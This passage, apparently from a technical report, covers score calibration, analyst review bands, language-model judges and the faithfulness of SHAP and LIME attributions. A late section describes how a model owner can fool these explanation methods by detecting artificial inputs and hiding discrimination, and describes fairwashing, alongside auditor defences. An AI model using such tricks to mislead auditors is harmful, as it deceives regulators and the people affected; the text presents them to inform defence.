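Each bin needs many cases. If 14 of 200 payments in the bin around 0.15 were fraudulent, the observed frequency is 7%, but the 95% margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points. The true frequency could be above the 9% threshold, so blocking could still be right. With 2,000 payments, the margin shrinks to about 1 point.

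Two common methods convert each score s into a better probability, using past cases that the model did not train on. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, 1 / (1 + e^(−(as + b))). It can work with little data because it estimates only a and b, but it cannot correct distortions of other shapes. Isotonic regression is more flexible because it assumes only that a higher score never means a lower risk, but it overfits small samples more easily. It sorts the cases by score, merges neighbouring groups wherever the observed frequency falls as the score rises, and replaces each score with its group's frequency. In the hate-speech tests, isotonic regression improved decisions more than Platt scaling and three other methods, and it was at least ten times faster than any of these.

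The bank can also move the threshold without changing the scores. If payments displayed at 0.19 are fraudulent 9% of the time, blocking above 0.19 has the same effect as recalibrating and blocking above 0.09, provided that risk never falls as the score rises. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) describes a method that finds the threshold without the cost formula. It tries each probability the model gave its training cases as a threshold, adds up the resulting costs on validation data and keeps the one with the lowest total. However, analysts would still see miscalibrated scores, and the bank would have to repeat the search whenever its costs changed.

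Neither repair can separate cases that have the same score but different risks. Suppose 400 payments have a score of 0.08, and 33 of them are fraudulent, so the score is about right. The fraud rate is 12% among 250 of the payments and 2% among the other 150. The bank lets all 400 through, although it should block the 250. Perez-Lebel and colleagues call this variation *grouping loss* and show that it does most harm near the threshold. Reducing it takes a better model or more information about each case. Methods that retrained part of the model, or fitted a second model on top, usually beat recalibration, but the slowest took about ten million times as much computing time as isotonic regression.

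### The review band

With two thresholds, the bank can send the uncertain payments between them to an analyst. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) works out which payments to send if scores are calibrated and reviewers are always right. When both kinds of mistake cost the same, reviewing a payment with score p prevents min(p, 1 − p) errors on average. This is highest at p = 0.5, so the band between the thresholds should be centred there.

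By the same reasoning, when costs are unequal, review is most valuable at the cost threshold. In the bank's case, reviewing a payment that the system would let through saves 10p, and reviewing one that it would block saves 1 − p. If a review costs half as much as a false alarm, it is worthwhile for scores between 0.05 and 0.50, a range that extends much further above the threshold of 0.09 than below it.

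The bank may have too few analysts to review a band this wide. Suppose 800 of the day's payments fall within it, and five analysts can review 60 each. The bank has to drop the 500 payments for which review saves the least, which has the same effect as putting a higher price on each review. If a price of 0.7 leaves 300 payments, the band runs from 0.07 to 0.30. One merchant's band, on a fraud scale of 1,000 points, was only 500 to 617. Analysts also make mistakes, which lowers the value of review and further narrows the band worth reviewing.

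A band whose average workload fits the team's capacity can still overwhelm the team in some periods. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) reports review workloads on three datasets. On one of them, ULB, the policy sent an average of 46% of cases to review, but a team that could handle 50% would have been overloaded in two fifths of the periods observed. In at least one period in twenty, every case went to review.

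Developers who choose a threshold by intuition can waste most of their reviewers' time. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) describes a system that classifies surface defects in manufactured parts and sends a case to a person whenever its confidence is below 0.90. In a test on 270 images, it sent 237 to review but had made errors on only two of them. Those two and 12 others had confidence below 0.60. The 223 images between 0.60 and 0.90 were all correct, so the model was underconfident, which a reliability diagram would have shown. Developers would still need to check a cut-off of 0.60 on new images before adopting it. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends choosing thresholds on validation data, subject to a cap on reviewer-hours, and then testing them on untouched data. If no threshold meets the limits on both errors and workload, the system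 should not run automatically.

### Scores written by language models

All of this assumes that the score has fine gradations and depends on the right facts. Scores that a language model writes as text often lack both properties.

A five-point scale gives the same mark to work of noticeably different quality. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) had language models rate answers to 580 questions from 1 to 5 and also compare the answers in pairs. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, the two methods conflicted for 23.32% of pairs. Some of these conflicts were unavoidable, because two answers that both score 4 count as a conflict whenever the judge prefers one in the direct comparison. But the comparisons also conflicted with each other in 15.22% of sets of five answers, where the judge's preferences were circular or it called A equal to B and B equal to C but not A equal to C.

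TrustJudge asks the model for a mark out of 100, then averages all the possible marks, weighted by the probability the model gives each, instead of taking only the most likely one. On a five-point scale, for example, two judges that each give 60% to a 4 would both output 4, but the average is 4.4 if the other 40% is on a 5 and 3.6 if it is on a 3. For comparisons, TrustJudge shows each pair in both orders and adds up the probabilities. Conflicts between marks and comparisons fell to 14.89%, and inconsistent sets to 4.40%. Much of the reduction in conflicts came from averaging on the original five-point scale, which brought them down to 17.08%. The method needs access to the model's probabilities, and it can make marks more consistent while leaving them too high.

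*Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares the marks with human ratings and uses conformal prediction to turn each mark into an interval. In the simplest form of this method, one collects cases that people have already rated, measures how far the model's mark was from each rating, and finds the distance that covers 90% of these differences. Adding this distance to a new mark and subtracting it from that mark gives the ends of an interval that should contain the human rating for about 90% of new cases, as long as they resemble the old ones. The guarantee holds on average and can fail for particular kinds of case.

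The researchers tested nine versions of the method with three judge models, using half of each dataset for calibration and half for testing, over 30 random splits. With GPT-4o mini as the judge and the version they thought best, intervals for the factual consistency of summaries were 0.69 points wide on average. Intervals for coherence were 2.62 points wide, about two thirds of the 1-to-5 scale, so a coherence score of 3 from this judge narrows down the human rating very little. On four reasoning datasets with only about 200 rated examples each, the intervals contained the human rating 84% to 86% of the time, and 87% to 90% after the researchers rounded the endpoints to possible ratings.

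The midpoint of the interval was also more accurate than the judge's own score. For fluency, the average error fell from 1.98 points to 0.49. The rank correlation with human ratings rose only from 0.22 to 0.33, so most of the gain came from correcting the judge's error of about two points, as recalibration would. Sheng and colleagues suggest sending cases with wide intervals to a person, which would create a review band based on uncertainty, but they did not test whether this improves decisions.

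Irrelevant details can also move a score. Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026), in *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, asked four language models to score the risk that psychiatric patients would need hospital care. They invented 50 patients, each with 15 relevant features such as diagnosis and depression rating, and then added up to 50 supposedly irrelevant ones, five at a time. Each model scored all 11 versions of each patient five times under each of four prompts, for 44,000 runs in total. They measured how far each patient's average score moved, in either direction, from the score without the additions.

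In their abstract, Panda and colleagues report a significant increase in instability for all models and prompts, but their detailed results are more mixed. The scores became steadily less stable in 10 of the 16 combinations of model and prompt at the 5% significance level, and in 8 at the stricter level they had set to allow for multiple tests. GPT-4o mini was affected with every prompt and Gemini 2.5 Flash with only one. The largest jump came with the first five features, which they take as a sign that even a little irrelevant information does harm. Some of that jump must come from random variation between runs, which would produce a difference from the baseline even if the features had no effect. A few of the features, such as exercise and relationship status, may also be relevant to mental health.

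The models gave clinical-sounding reasons for the weights they assigned to trivial facts. One reply took 0.1 off the risk for picking up litter, citing "healthy lifestyle choices", and another added 0.5 for having a driving licence, saying it could be a barrier to getting care. Panda and colleagues did not check whether these stated weights matched the features' actual effects, so we can't tell from the replies what moved the scores. The models in all three studies are older or smaller than the best current ones, which may do better. Anyone using a newer model can easily repeat the audit by adding irrelevant facts to real cases and checking whether the score changes.

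### What an explanation can add near the threshold

Attributions usually explain why a case differs from the average, but someone deciding a borderline case needs to know why it is on one side of the threshold. Suppose the average loan applicant scores 0.10, the threshold for refusal is 0.30 and one applicant scores 0.32. The attributions are +0.15 for high debts, +0.04 for a missed payment and +0.03 for a short time in the job. If the effects simply add up, removing any one of the three would bring the score below 0.30, although the attributions make the debts look like the reason for the refusal.

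The lender could instead use applicants who scored just under the threshold as the baseline for the attributions. The attributions would then account for only the last 0.02 or so of the score, and some might change sign. For example, an income of $40,000 counts in the applicant's favour if the average is $35,000, but against them if applicants who narrowly qualified earned $45,000. This arithmetic shows that the two lists explain different comparisons, but not that loan officers make better decisions with the second list.

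Explanations can also expose a feature that the model uses wrongly. Suppose that, among the 400 payments with a score of 0.08, the 150 safer ones all owe much of their score to a new country. An analyst who keeps seeing that reason beside customers on holiday could compare the outcomes of the two groups and find the difference between 2% and 12%. Borderline cases are worth checking because a small correction there can change the decision. There is reasonable evidence that correcting scores by group helps. Perez-Lebel and colleagues found that recalibrating separately within groups of similar cases improved decisions more than ordinary recalibration, but software found those groups without using explanations. The evidence that people can find such errors by reading reasons comes mostly from individual projects, such as Rudin's work on New York's electrical grid, and this approach depends on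 the reasons being faithful.

A third possibility is to send a case to a person when its explanation fails a check, whatever its score. The ordinary review band will not do this, as *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues, 2025) found. The researchers asked people who knew football to rate SHAP explanations of a model that predicts whether a shot will score, with five ratings for each of 1,050 shots. When a good explanation was compared with a bad one, the model's confidence was higher for the good one 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance. REX, a filter trained on such ratings, ranked the good one higher 64% of the time, after the researchers had removed explanations on which the raters disagreed.

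That result is modest, and the ratings measured whether explanations were plausible, not whether they were faithful. REX can account for faithfulness, as it did in tests on five other datasets with simulated ratings, but it is not designed to catch wrong predictions. It also withholds the explanation along with the prediction, so the reviewer never sees odd reasons that might reveal a fault in the model.

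Alsayed (2026) tested whether such checks improve decisions about job interviews in *When AI Should Not Decide*. A language model judged invented answers against three criteria and quoted evidence for each judgement. The system deferred to a person if the evidence was insufficient, if a quotation did not appear in the answer, or if rewording the answer changed the recommendation. On 216 test answers, it made a recommendation for 85% and disagreed with the reference judgement on 3.8% of those. With the evidence check alone, the figures were 93% and 4.5%. Deferring only when the average score fell within a set range gave the lowest disagreement, 1.95%, but produced recommendations for only 71% of answers, so the comparison does not establish which method is better at the same workload.

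The rewording check deferred 11 more cases, and the system had disagreed with the reference on only one of them. Deferring 11 cases at random would have caught about 0.5 errors on average, so catching one is very weak evidence that the check works. That one may not have been an error either, because the reference judgements came from AI-assisted annotation without independent human assessors.

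## Proofs and tests for feature attributions

The evidence on whether attributions are faithful comes from proofs, which hold for every model of a certain type, and from tests on particular models.

### How SHAP divides up a score

SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players who earned it together. The features are the players, and the payoff is the difference between the score for the case and the score for a baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give the attribution of feature i as

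φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. In the simplest version, v(S) is the score when the features in S have the case's values and the others have the baseline's. Suppose we start from the baseline, switch the features to the case's values one at a time, and credit each feature with the resulting change in the score. The formula gives feature i's average credit over all possible orders of switching.

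No other rule satisfies all four of these conditions, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to the case's score minus the baseline's.
- Symmetry: two features that the model treats alike get equal attributions if their values are equal in the case and in the baseline.
- Dummy: a feature that the model ignores gets zero.
- Linearity: if a score is a weighted sum of two models' scores, its attributions are the same weighted sum of their attributions.

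Suppose a fraud model has two yes-or-no features, a new device (A) and a new country (B), and computes

f = 0.1 + 0.3A + 0.1B + 0.4AB.

A payment with both features scores 0.9, and the baseline, a payment with neither, scores 0.1, which leaves 0.8 to divide between the features. If the device switches first, the score goes from 0.1 to 0.4 and then to 0.9, so the device gets 0.3 and the country 0.5. If the country switches first, the score goes from 0.1 to 0.2 and then to 0.9, so the country gets 0.1 and the device 0.7. Averaging the two orders gives the device 0.5 and the country 0.3, so the device is the main reason.

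Now suppose the analyst wants to know why this payment scored higher than other payments from new devices. The baseline becomes A = 1 and B = 0, which scores 0.4. The device is the same in both payments, so it gets 0, and the country gets the whole difference of 0.5. The main reason is now different, although the model and the score are the same. Both lists are correct because they answer different questions, so a narrative that gives the new device as the main reason without mentioning the baseline is incomplete.

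SHAP usually averages over many baseline cases, which someone has to choose. In *Explainable Machine Learning for Fraud Detection*, Psychoula, Gutmann and colleagues (2021) explained the same card transaction against a baseline of only normal transactions and then against one of only fraudulent ones. The explanations stayed fairly consistent for logistic regression and a single decision tree, but were more sensitive to the baseline for a random forest, boosted trees and a neural network. The researchers concluded that fraud detection has no obvious reference point.

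Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* and supported it with a theorem that only one method has three properties similar to the axioms above. According to *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025), they did not prove it. Sundararajan and Najmi object that such theorems settle little because developers can define v(S) in many ways, each giving a different "unique" answer. For example, each of the two lists for the payment satisfies all four axioms for its own baseline.

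### How LIME fits a model around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME to work with any scoring model. LIME makes many altered copies of the case by switching random features off, and runs the scoring model on each copy. It then fits a linear model to the results, using only a few features, and takes the attributions from the coefficients. A copy at distance D from the original has a weight of e^(−D²/σ²) in the fit, so closer copies count for more. The developer chooses σ.

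This choice matters even for the two-feature payment. Its four possible versions score 0.9, 0.4 (country off), 0.2 (device off) and 0.1 (both off). If all four get equal weight, the best linear fit gives the device 0.5 and the country 0.3, the same as SHAP with the first baseline. If σ is small, the version with both features off gets almost no weight, and the fit approaches 0.7 for the device and 0.5 for the country, which is how much the score falls when each feature is switched off alone. These amounts add up to 1.2, although switching off both features lowers the score by only 0.8.

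Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that no linear model will be faithful if the scoring model is strongly curved even near the case. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the altered copies and showing the user that measurement. This seems like the minimum for any software that displays LIME's results.

In one example, a text classifier distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, but LIME showed that its prediction for one post relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. The researchers could confirm the problem without trusting LIME, because "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples and 99% of those were about atheism.

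### Features that move together

LIME switches features off independently, so some of its copies describe impossible cases, such as an applicant with a low income, large debts and a low ratio of debt to income. *Interventional* SHAP can also create impossible cases, because it fills in missing features with values from other cases without checking that the combination makes sense. *Conditional* SHAP uses only values that are likely given the features it has already fixed. The two versions of SHAP give the same answer when the features are independent, but usually differ otherwise.

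Merrick and Taly (2019) show in *The Explanation Game* that conditional SHAP can attribute part of a discriminatory decision to a legitimate feature that the model never used. In their example, a moving company's model recommends every man and no woman, regardless of whether the applicant lifts well. In the data, 50% of applicants are men who lift well, 40% are men who don't, and 10% are women who don't. A man who lifts well scores 1, compared with an average of 0.9. Interventional SHAP attributes the whole difference of 0.10 to his sex. Conditional SHAP attributes 0.05 to his sex and 0.05 to his lifting, because every good lifter in the data is a man, so knowing that someone lifts well is enough to predict a recommendation.

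Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that each version has its uses. They trained a linear model without body mass index on health records from 25,535 people to predict who would die within five years. Conditional SHAP still gave body mass index some credit because it is correlated with features the model used, such as waist size. Conditional SHAP also splits credit among correlated features the model uses. Suppose a model computes x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, each feature averages 0, and all three equal 1 in the case being explained. If the features are independent, they get 1, 2 and 3. If x₂ and x₃ are instead always equal, they get 2.5 each.

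The researchers then tested both versions on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. For each applicant, they ranked the features by attribution and replaced up to ten of them, one at a time, with their average values. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking. In a simulated search for the genes that determine a drug response, the conditional ranking found more of the right genes. So interventional SHAP is the better choice for explaining what drove a score, while conditional SHAP can reveal more about the data. However, the interventional version runs the model on combinations of feature values that never occur, where nobody has had reason to check the model's behaviour.

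Correlation causes a further problem when a lender retrains its model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful to each model, stable across retraining and complete, meaning it orders every pair of features. If two features carry nearly the same information, two equally good models can rely on them in opposite orders. A method that gives both models the same ranking must then be wrong about one of them, unless it declares a tie.

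Their example is a credit model that uses income and the ratio of debt to income. If the lender retrained it 20 times on the same data, changing only the random seed, income could be the top reason about half the time and the debt ratio the other half. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. These rankings order features by their importance across a whole dataset, but the reasons given to one applicant can presumably change in the same way.

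Caraker and colleagues recommend training 25 or more models, averaging their SHAP values and reporting ties. That makes the list of features stable, but the average describes a group of models. If a lender uses only one of them to score applicants, that model's own attributions are more faithful, even though another training run could have produced different ones.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

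*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) shows that SHAP attributions do not generally justify predictions about what would happen if a feature changed. Many people read attributions as such predictions. For example, if a loan's length has a positive attribution, they expect a slightly shorter loan to lower the score.

A model with one feature shows why. Suppose a risk score depends only on the length of the loan, one applicant scores 0.30 and the average is 0.20. Efficiency then requires an attribution of +0.10 for loan length, whether shortening the loan by a month would lower the score, raise it or leave it unchanged.

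The main theorem covers every method that is complete (the efficiency axiom) and linear, which includes SHAP and integrated gradients, a similar method for neural networks. Someone sees only the attributions and has to decide between two descriptions of how the score responds to a feature near the case, such as "it rises" and "it falls". For any rule they might use,

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1,

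where each term is the rule's worst-case probability of being right when one of the two descriptions is true. Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 + 0.5, so no rule has a better guarantee than a coin.

The theorem has two main assumptions. The first is that the baseline includes values outside the range of changes the person is asking about. The second is that the possible models can behave in any way near the case and be piecewise linear elsewhere, as neural networks of reasonable size can. The proof uses the model's behaviour far from the case to adjust the attribution. For any behaviour near the case and any attribution, some model has both, so two models can respond in opposite ways near the case and have identical attributions.

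This is a worst-case result, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether the problem arises in models produced by ordinary training. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of them tables (one of credit approvals) and three collections of images. For 20 cases from each dataset, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attributions predicted how the output changed. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and the plain gradient, which measures the response to a tiny change, sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did well on images. The problem therefore also occurs in ordinary trained models, although 20 cases per dataset is a small sample.

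Despite the theorem, attributions do answer the question for linear models. This is consistent with the LendingClub result, since that model was a logistic regression. Gradients are also reliable for small enough changes, and anyone who can run the model can try counterfactual inputs instead. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes if there is a limit on how fast the output can change. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether changing ten features by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 runs will detect such a change more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. By the same formula, five runs are enough for a single feature, so a lender has little reason to guess from attributions whether a shorter loan would help.

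Later papers sometimes misreport the theorem. Caraker and colleagues, for example, write that it proves completeness and linearity cannot coexist, although SHAP has both. It is a mistake to use SHAP's division of the score to answer a different question, but the theorem does not show that the division itself is wrong.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues extend the argument to decision trees in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025, revised November 2026). They call an explanation informative if it narrows down what the model might predict for other cases more than the score alone does. SHAP is never informative about trees of unlimited depth, because such a tree can put any finite list of other cases into tiny leaves of their own and give them any scores without changing the attributions for the case being explained. A limit on depth also limits the number of leaves, and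 SHAP then becomes informative.

The negative result holds even for additive models whose curves are trees of unlimited depth. In these models, interventional SHAP gives exactly what each feature contributed compared with its average, so an attribution can be perfectly faithful for one applicant and reveal nothing about another. A single counterfactual input that reverses the decision has the same limitation unless it is the closest such input or the model is simple. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers accompany each explanation with information about the model's stability. Their positive results are weaker than they may seem, because an explanation counts as informative if it has any chance of ruling out even one pattern of predictions.

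### Tests that remove features

Proofs cannot establish how well a method works on a given model, so researchers also test attributions by experiment. The *deletion* test removes features in order of attribution, largest first, and records the score after each step. For the payment that scores 0.9, removing the device first gives 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, while removing the country first gives 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. The faster fall is evidence that the device's higher rank is correct. The *insertion* test starts with all features removed and adds them back in the same order, and a faster rise is better. Researchers usually report the area under the curve of scores.

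The weakness is that "removing" a feature means replacing its value with another. Suppose a model computes 2A + 5B, and a case has A = 10 and B = 1. Replacing A with zero lowers the score by 20, while replacing B with zero lowers it by 5, so the best ranking puts A first. Adding the same small amount of random noise to each feature instead changes the score more for B, so the best ranking puts B first. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Back to the Baseline* that, for linear models, the optimal attribution method when features are replaced with zero differs from the optimal method when noise is added. They also ran the deletion test on more than 15 methods with an image classifier, and the methods' ranking depended heavily on the replacement.

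Insertion gave more stable rankings, but because of a flaw in the test. It starts from an image made entirely of replacement values, and 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike the classifier's training images. The test therefore mostly measured how quickly a method made the image resemble the training images. None of the usual replacements both removed the information and kept the image realistic.

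Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which Namazov and colleagues measured on court cases, apply the same idea by removing a whole group of features and by keeping only that group, respectively. Both tests also need a replacement for the removed features, and they can conflict when features are redundant. If a model gives 0.9 to any payment with a new device, a new country or both, removing the device from a payment that has both doesn't change the score. An explanation that mentions only the device then gets a perfect result for sufficiency and zero for comprehensiveness.

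A developer can also optimise attributions directly for a test score. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) describes attributions that optimise the insertion curve, and points out that insertion and deletion measure how outputs respond to inputs, not what happens inside the model. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimises the area under both curves, and its evaluation uses two kinds of replacement because the results are sensitive to such settings. When a method optimises a test, a high score on that test is weak evidence that the method would pass a different one.

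*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) applies deletion and insertion to language models, removing 5% of the tokens at a time. It counts how often the model's answer changes instead of measuring how much its probability changes. This count is more relevant to decisions made at a threshold, where a large change in score may leave the decision the same. It also reduces the usual version's bias towards attribution methods that themselves set features to zero and measure the change in probability.

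### Retraining, random weights and known answers

One way to avoid unrealistic inputs is to remove the highest-ranked features from all the training data, train a new model and measure how much accuracy is lost. Inputs without those features then match the data the new model was trained on. But the attributions describe the original model, and the new one may work differently. Without the loan grade in Pratama and Tseng's credit data, for example, a new model would probably rely more on the default record and might lose little accuracy. The grade would then look unimportant, although the original model depended on it heavily. This test shows which features the others cannot replace, which depends more on the data than on the model.

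Another test randomizes the model's weights. A model with random weights has learned nothing, so its explanations should differ from the trained model's. Picard and colleagues describe how early work on image classifiers used this test to find methods whose explanations hardly changed, and so depended on the image rather than the classifier. Failing the test is strong evidence against a method. Passing it is only weak evidence that the method works, since an explanation can change with the weights and still be wrong both times.

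The most direct test of a feature attribution method is to apply it to a model whose workings researchers already know. *XAI-Units* (2025) provides hand-built models, including one in which some features cancel the effect of others, and runs the same experiments on trained models for comparison. But a method that succeeds on small artificial models may still fail on the ones that banks use.

When researchers don't know the correct attributions, they sometimes use another model's as the reference, which makes the test much less convincing. Psychoula and colleagues used a public dataset of card transactions in which 3.49% were fraudulent, and kept 24 of its 433 features. They took the coefficients of a logistic regression as the ground truth because the model is transparent and regulators widely accept it. For one transaction, they then listed the ten features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest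 for their other models. LIME's list shared seven features with the logistic regression's top ten, and SHAP's shared eight. Two random lists of ten from 24 features would share about four.

This is weak evidence that LIME and SHAP were faithful. A random forest may usefully rely on features that a logistic regression does not, and a faithful explanation would then differ from the supposed ground truth. The coefficients describe the logistic regression's behaviour in general, while the attributions concerned one transaction. The logistic regression also predicted fraud poorly, with an area under the curve of 0.533, where 0.5 is chance. SHAP's lists for two models that detect unusual transactions shared only four features with the logistic regression, but this doesn't show that SHAP was wrong about those models.

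*TabSHAP* (2026) has a similar problem. It computes attributions for a language model trained to classify table rows, and uses SHAP's attributions for a separate boosted-tree model as a "proxy ground truth". If the two sets of attributions match, both models may rely on the same features. If they don't, the attributions may be wrong, or the models may rely on different features.

### How recent benchmarks rate the methods

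Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 give conflicting results on how faithful SHAP and LIME are. *VARSHAP* (2025) compares several methods across a range of models and measures, and a version of SHAP that fills in missing features from the data often ranks first for faithfulness. In *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025), SHAP's average insertion score is worse than that of random attributions. That test replaces features with random numbers from a bell curve, so many of the altered cases may have been unrealistic. The conflicting results are probably due as much to the tests as to SHAP.

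*Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (2026) reports results for a neural network on three datasets, with 95% confidence intervals over ten training runs.

| Attributions | First dataset | Second dataset | Third dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.58 ± 0.04 | 0.56 ± 0.06 | 0.65 ± 0.03 |
| LIME | 0.79 ± 0.05 | 0.66 ± 0.07 | 0.79 ± 0.04 |
| SHAP | 0.79 ± 0.05 | 0.62 ± 0.08 | 0.86 ± 0.05 |

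Random attributions score about 0.6 on this measure, so 0.79 is less impressive than it looks. On the second dataset, the intervals for LIME and SHAP both overlap with the interval for random attributions, though both methods clearly beat random attributions on two others. It would be hard to choose between LIME and SHAP using these figures. If a developer reported only SHAP's 0.62, readers would not know that random attributions scored 0.56.

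The score that represents chance also varies between measures. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses a measure that runs from −1 to 1 and compares each feature's attribution with the change in the prediction when the software alters that feature. A faithfulness score of 0.6 would be good on that scale but no better than chance on the scale in the table.

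Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every attribution method depends on assumptions, such as the choice of baseline and what it means for a feature to be absent, and that researchers should state these assumptions with their results. It makes sense for a lender or fraud team to test attributions on its own model, using replacement values that could occur in its own data, and to include random attributions for comparison.

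### SHAP on a language model's internal features

Most of these tests concern input features, but researchers also want to know which internal features of a language model drive its output. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested SHAP on GPT-2 Small, an old language model with 124 million parameters, as it processed film reviews. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts a model's internal activity into a long list of features, most of which are zero at any one time. Ideally, each feature represents one recognisable concept.

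Xie and Al-Moubayed trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from 32,768 features whether a review was positive. The probe was 76% accurate. They then used SHAP to give each feature an attribution for the probe's prediction. To measure the features' real effects, they increased 116 of them one at a time and recorded how far each increase shifted GPT-2's preference between "wonderful" and "awful".

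The size of a feature's attribution correlated weakly with the size of its effect (rank correlation 0.256). The sign of the attribution did not predict the direction of the effect (−0.054, not significantly different from zero). A probe made from a small neural network gave similar results, with correlations of 0.279 for size and −0.157 for direction, the second again not significant. When the researchers repeated the test on random samples of 20 features, none of the correlations remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

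SHAP explained the probe, but the researchers measured the effects on GPT-2, which may use the features differently. These figures therefore do not show that SHAP described the probe badly.

Averaging the attributions over 2,000 sentences also helps explain why they did not predict direction. For the simple probe, a feature's average attribution is its coefficient times the difference between the feature's mean in those sentences and its mean in a background sample of 100. Both samples came from the same collection of reviews, so the size and sign of that difference are mostly due to chance. The coefficients alone predicted direction fairly well, with a correlation of 0.410. When the researchers used attributions for individual sentences and considered only active features, the attributions correlated weakly with direction, at 0.14 for the simple probe and 0.09 for the neural network.

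In another test, the researchers edited sentences so they knew what had changed. When they added a clause that expressed an opinion, SHAP ranked an affected feature above an unaffected one 79% of the time. When they deleted the one word that expressed an opinion, SHAP did so only 52% of the time, about the same as chance.

The most useful finding for other settings is that attribution methods can agree with each other and still be poor guides to what the model would do. With the neural-network probe, SHAP and two gradient methods had rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with each other, but all three were only weakly related to the measured effects. Running a second attribution method may therefore not be enough to check SHAP.

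### How a biased model can look harmless

All of this assumes that the model's owner wants the attributions to be right. In 2020, Slack and colleagues showed that an owner who does not can deceive both LIME and SHAP. The attack exploits the artificial cases that these methods create. The owner adds a component that recognises these cases by their combinations of values, which rarely occur in real data. The model then discriminates when the applicant is real, for example by refusing people of a certain race, but uses a harmless feature when the case is artificial. Because LIME and SHAP base their explanations mainly on the model's outputs for artificial cases, they give the harmless feature as the reason.

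Günther and colleagues prove a mathematical version of this for interventional SHAP. Suppose features A and B are always equal in real cases, and the score is 0.1 when both are 0 and 0.9 when both are 1. SHAP also uses the scores of the two mixed cases, which never occur, so the owner can set them freely. If the score is 0.9 when A = 1 and B = 0, and 0.1 in the opposite case, SHAP attributes the whole difference of 0.8 to A. If the owner swaps those two scores, SHAP attributes it all to B instead, though no real applicant's score changes.

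*Fairwashing* is a general name for using explanations to make an unfair model look fair. The owner can leave the model unchanged, search for a simple set of rules that matches most of its decisions without mentioning race, and present those rules as the explanation. This is the reverse of the mistake Rudin sees in ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, where a substitute model used race and the original may not have. Günther and colleagues also mention a method for developing a model whose explanations always look harmless.

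A bank has little reason to deceive its own fraud analysts, so these attacks matter most when an outsider, such as a regulator or a software vendor's customer, has to rely on the owner's explanations. Conditional SHAP is one defence because it uses realistic combinations of feature values, which leaves the hidden component fewer unrealistic inputs to detect. But it can also give credit to features that the model ignores, as it did with the men-only hiring rule, so it may conceal discrimination even when the owner has not tried to hide it.

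A better defence is for an auditor to compare the scores of real applicants who are similar in every recorded respect except race. The owner cannot treat these cases differently without changing how the model treats actual applicants. The comparison requires a record of each applicant's race and enough similar pairs, and it can miss discrimination that works through a feature correlated with race, such as postcode. Comparing refusal rates between groups can reveal that kind of discrimination, although a difference in rates may have other causes.

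An auditor with full access can also run the model on real cases and slightly altered copies, and check whether it uses different features for the artificial cases. If the owner uses a scorecard, the auditor only needs to confirm that it reproduces the scores applicants received.

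## Audits of narratives written from attributions

A language model that turns attributions into prose can make mistakes. These are easier to find than mistakes in the attributions themselves, because the narrative can be checked against the attributions in the prompt. Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, tested what language models do when the attributions conflict with common sense. They took 60 cases from three datasets (football matches, German Credit and school students) and computed SHAP attributions for a random forest's predictions. Four language models each wrote a narrative for every case from its four largest attributions. The researchers then repeated the test with false attributions, made by reversing the order of importance and flipping every sign, so a table might now show that scoring five goals hurt a team's chance of winning the man-of-the-match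 award.

The narratives gave the wrong direction for at most 4% of features when the models received the true attributions. When the attributions were reversed, the narratives contradicted the table for 15% to 31% of features, depending on the model, each time giving the true direction. In the student data, the models most often changed the direction for the number of classes a student had failed before, and it is hard to invent a reason why past failures would help someone pass.

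Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues suggest that the models relied on their prior knowledge over the prompt. The direction of the changes is weak evidence for this, since undoing a nonsensical sign nearly always produces a sensible statement. The better evidence is that errors became several times more common and clustered on the feature whose reversed sign was hardest to justify. Real models also produce surprising attributions, so similar errors could occur in a lender's system even though nobody would deliberately reverse the signs there.

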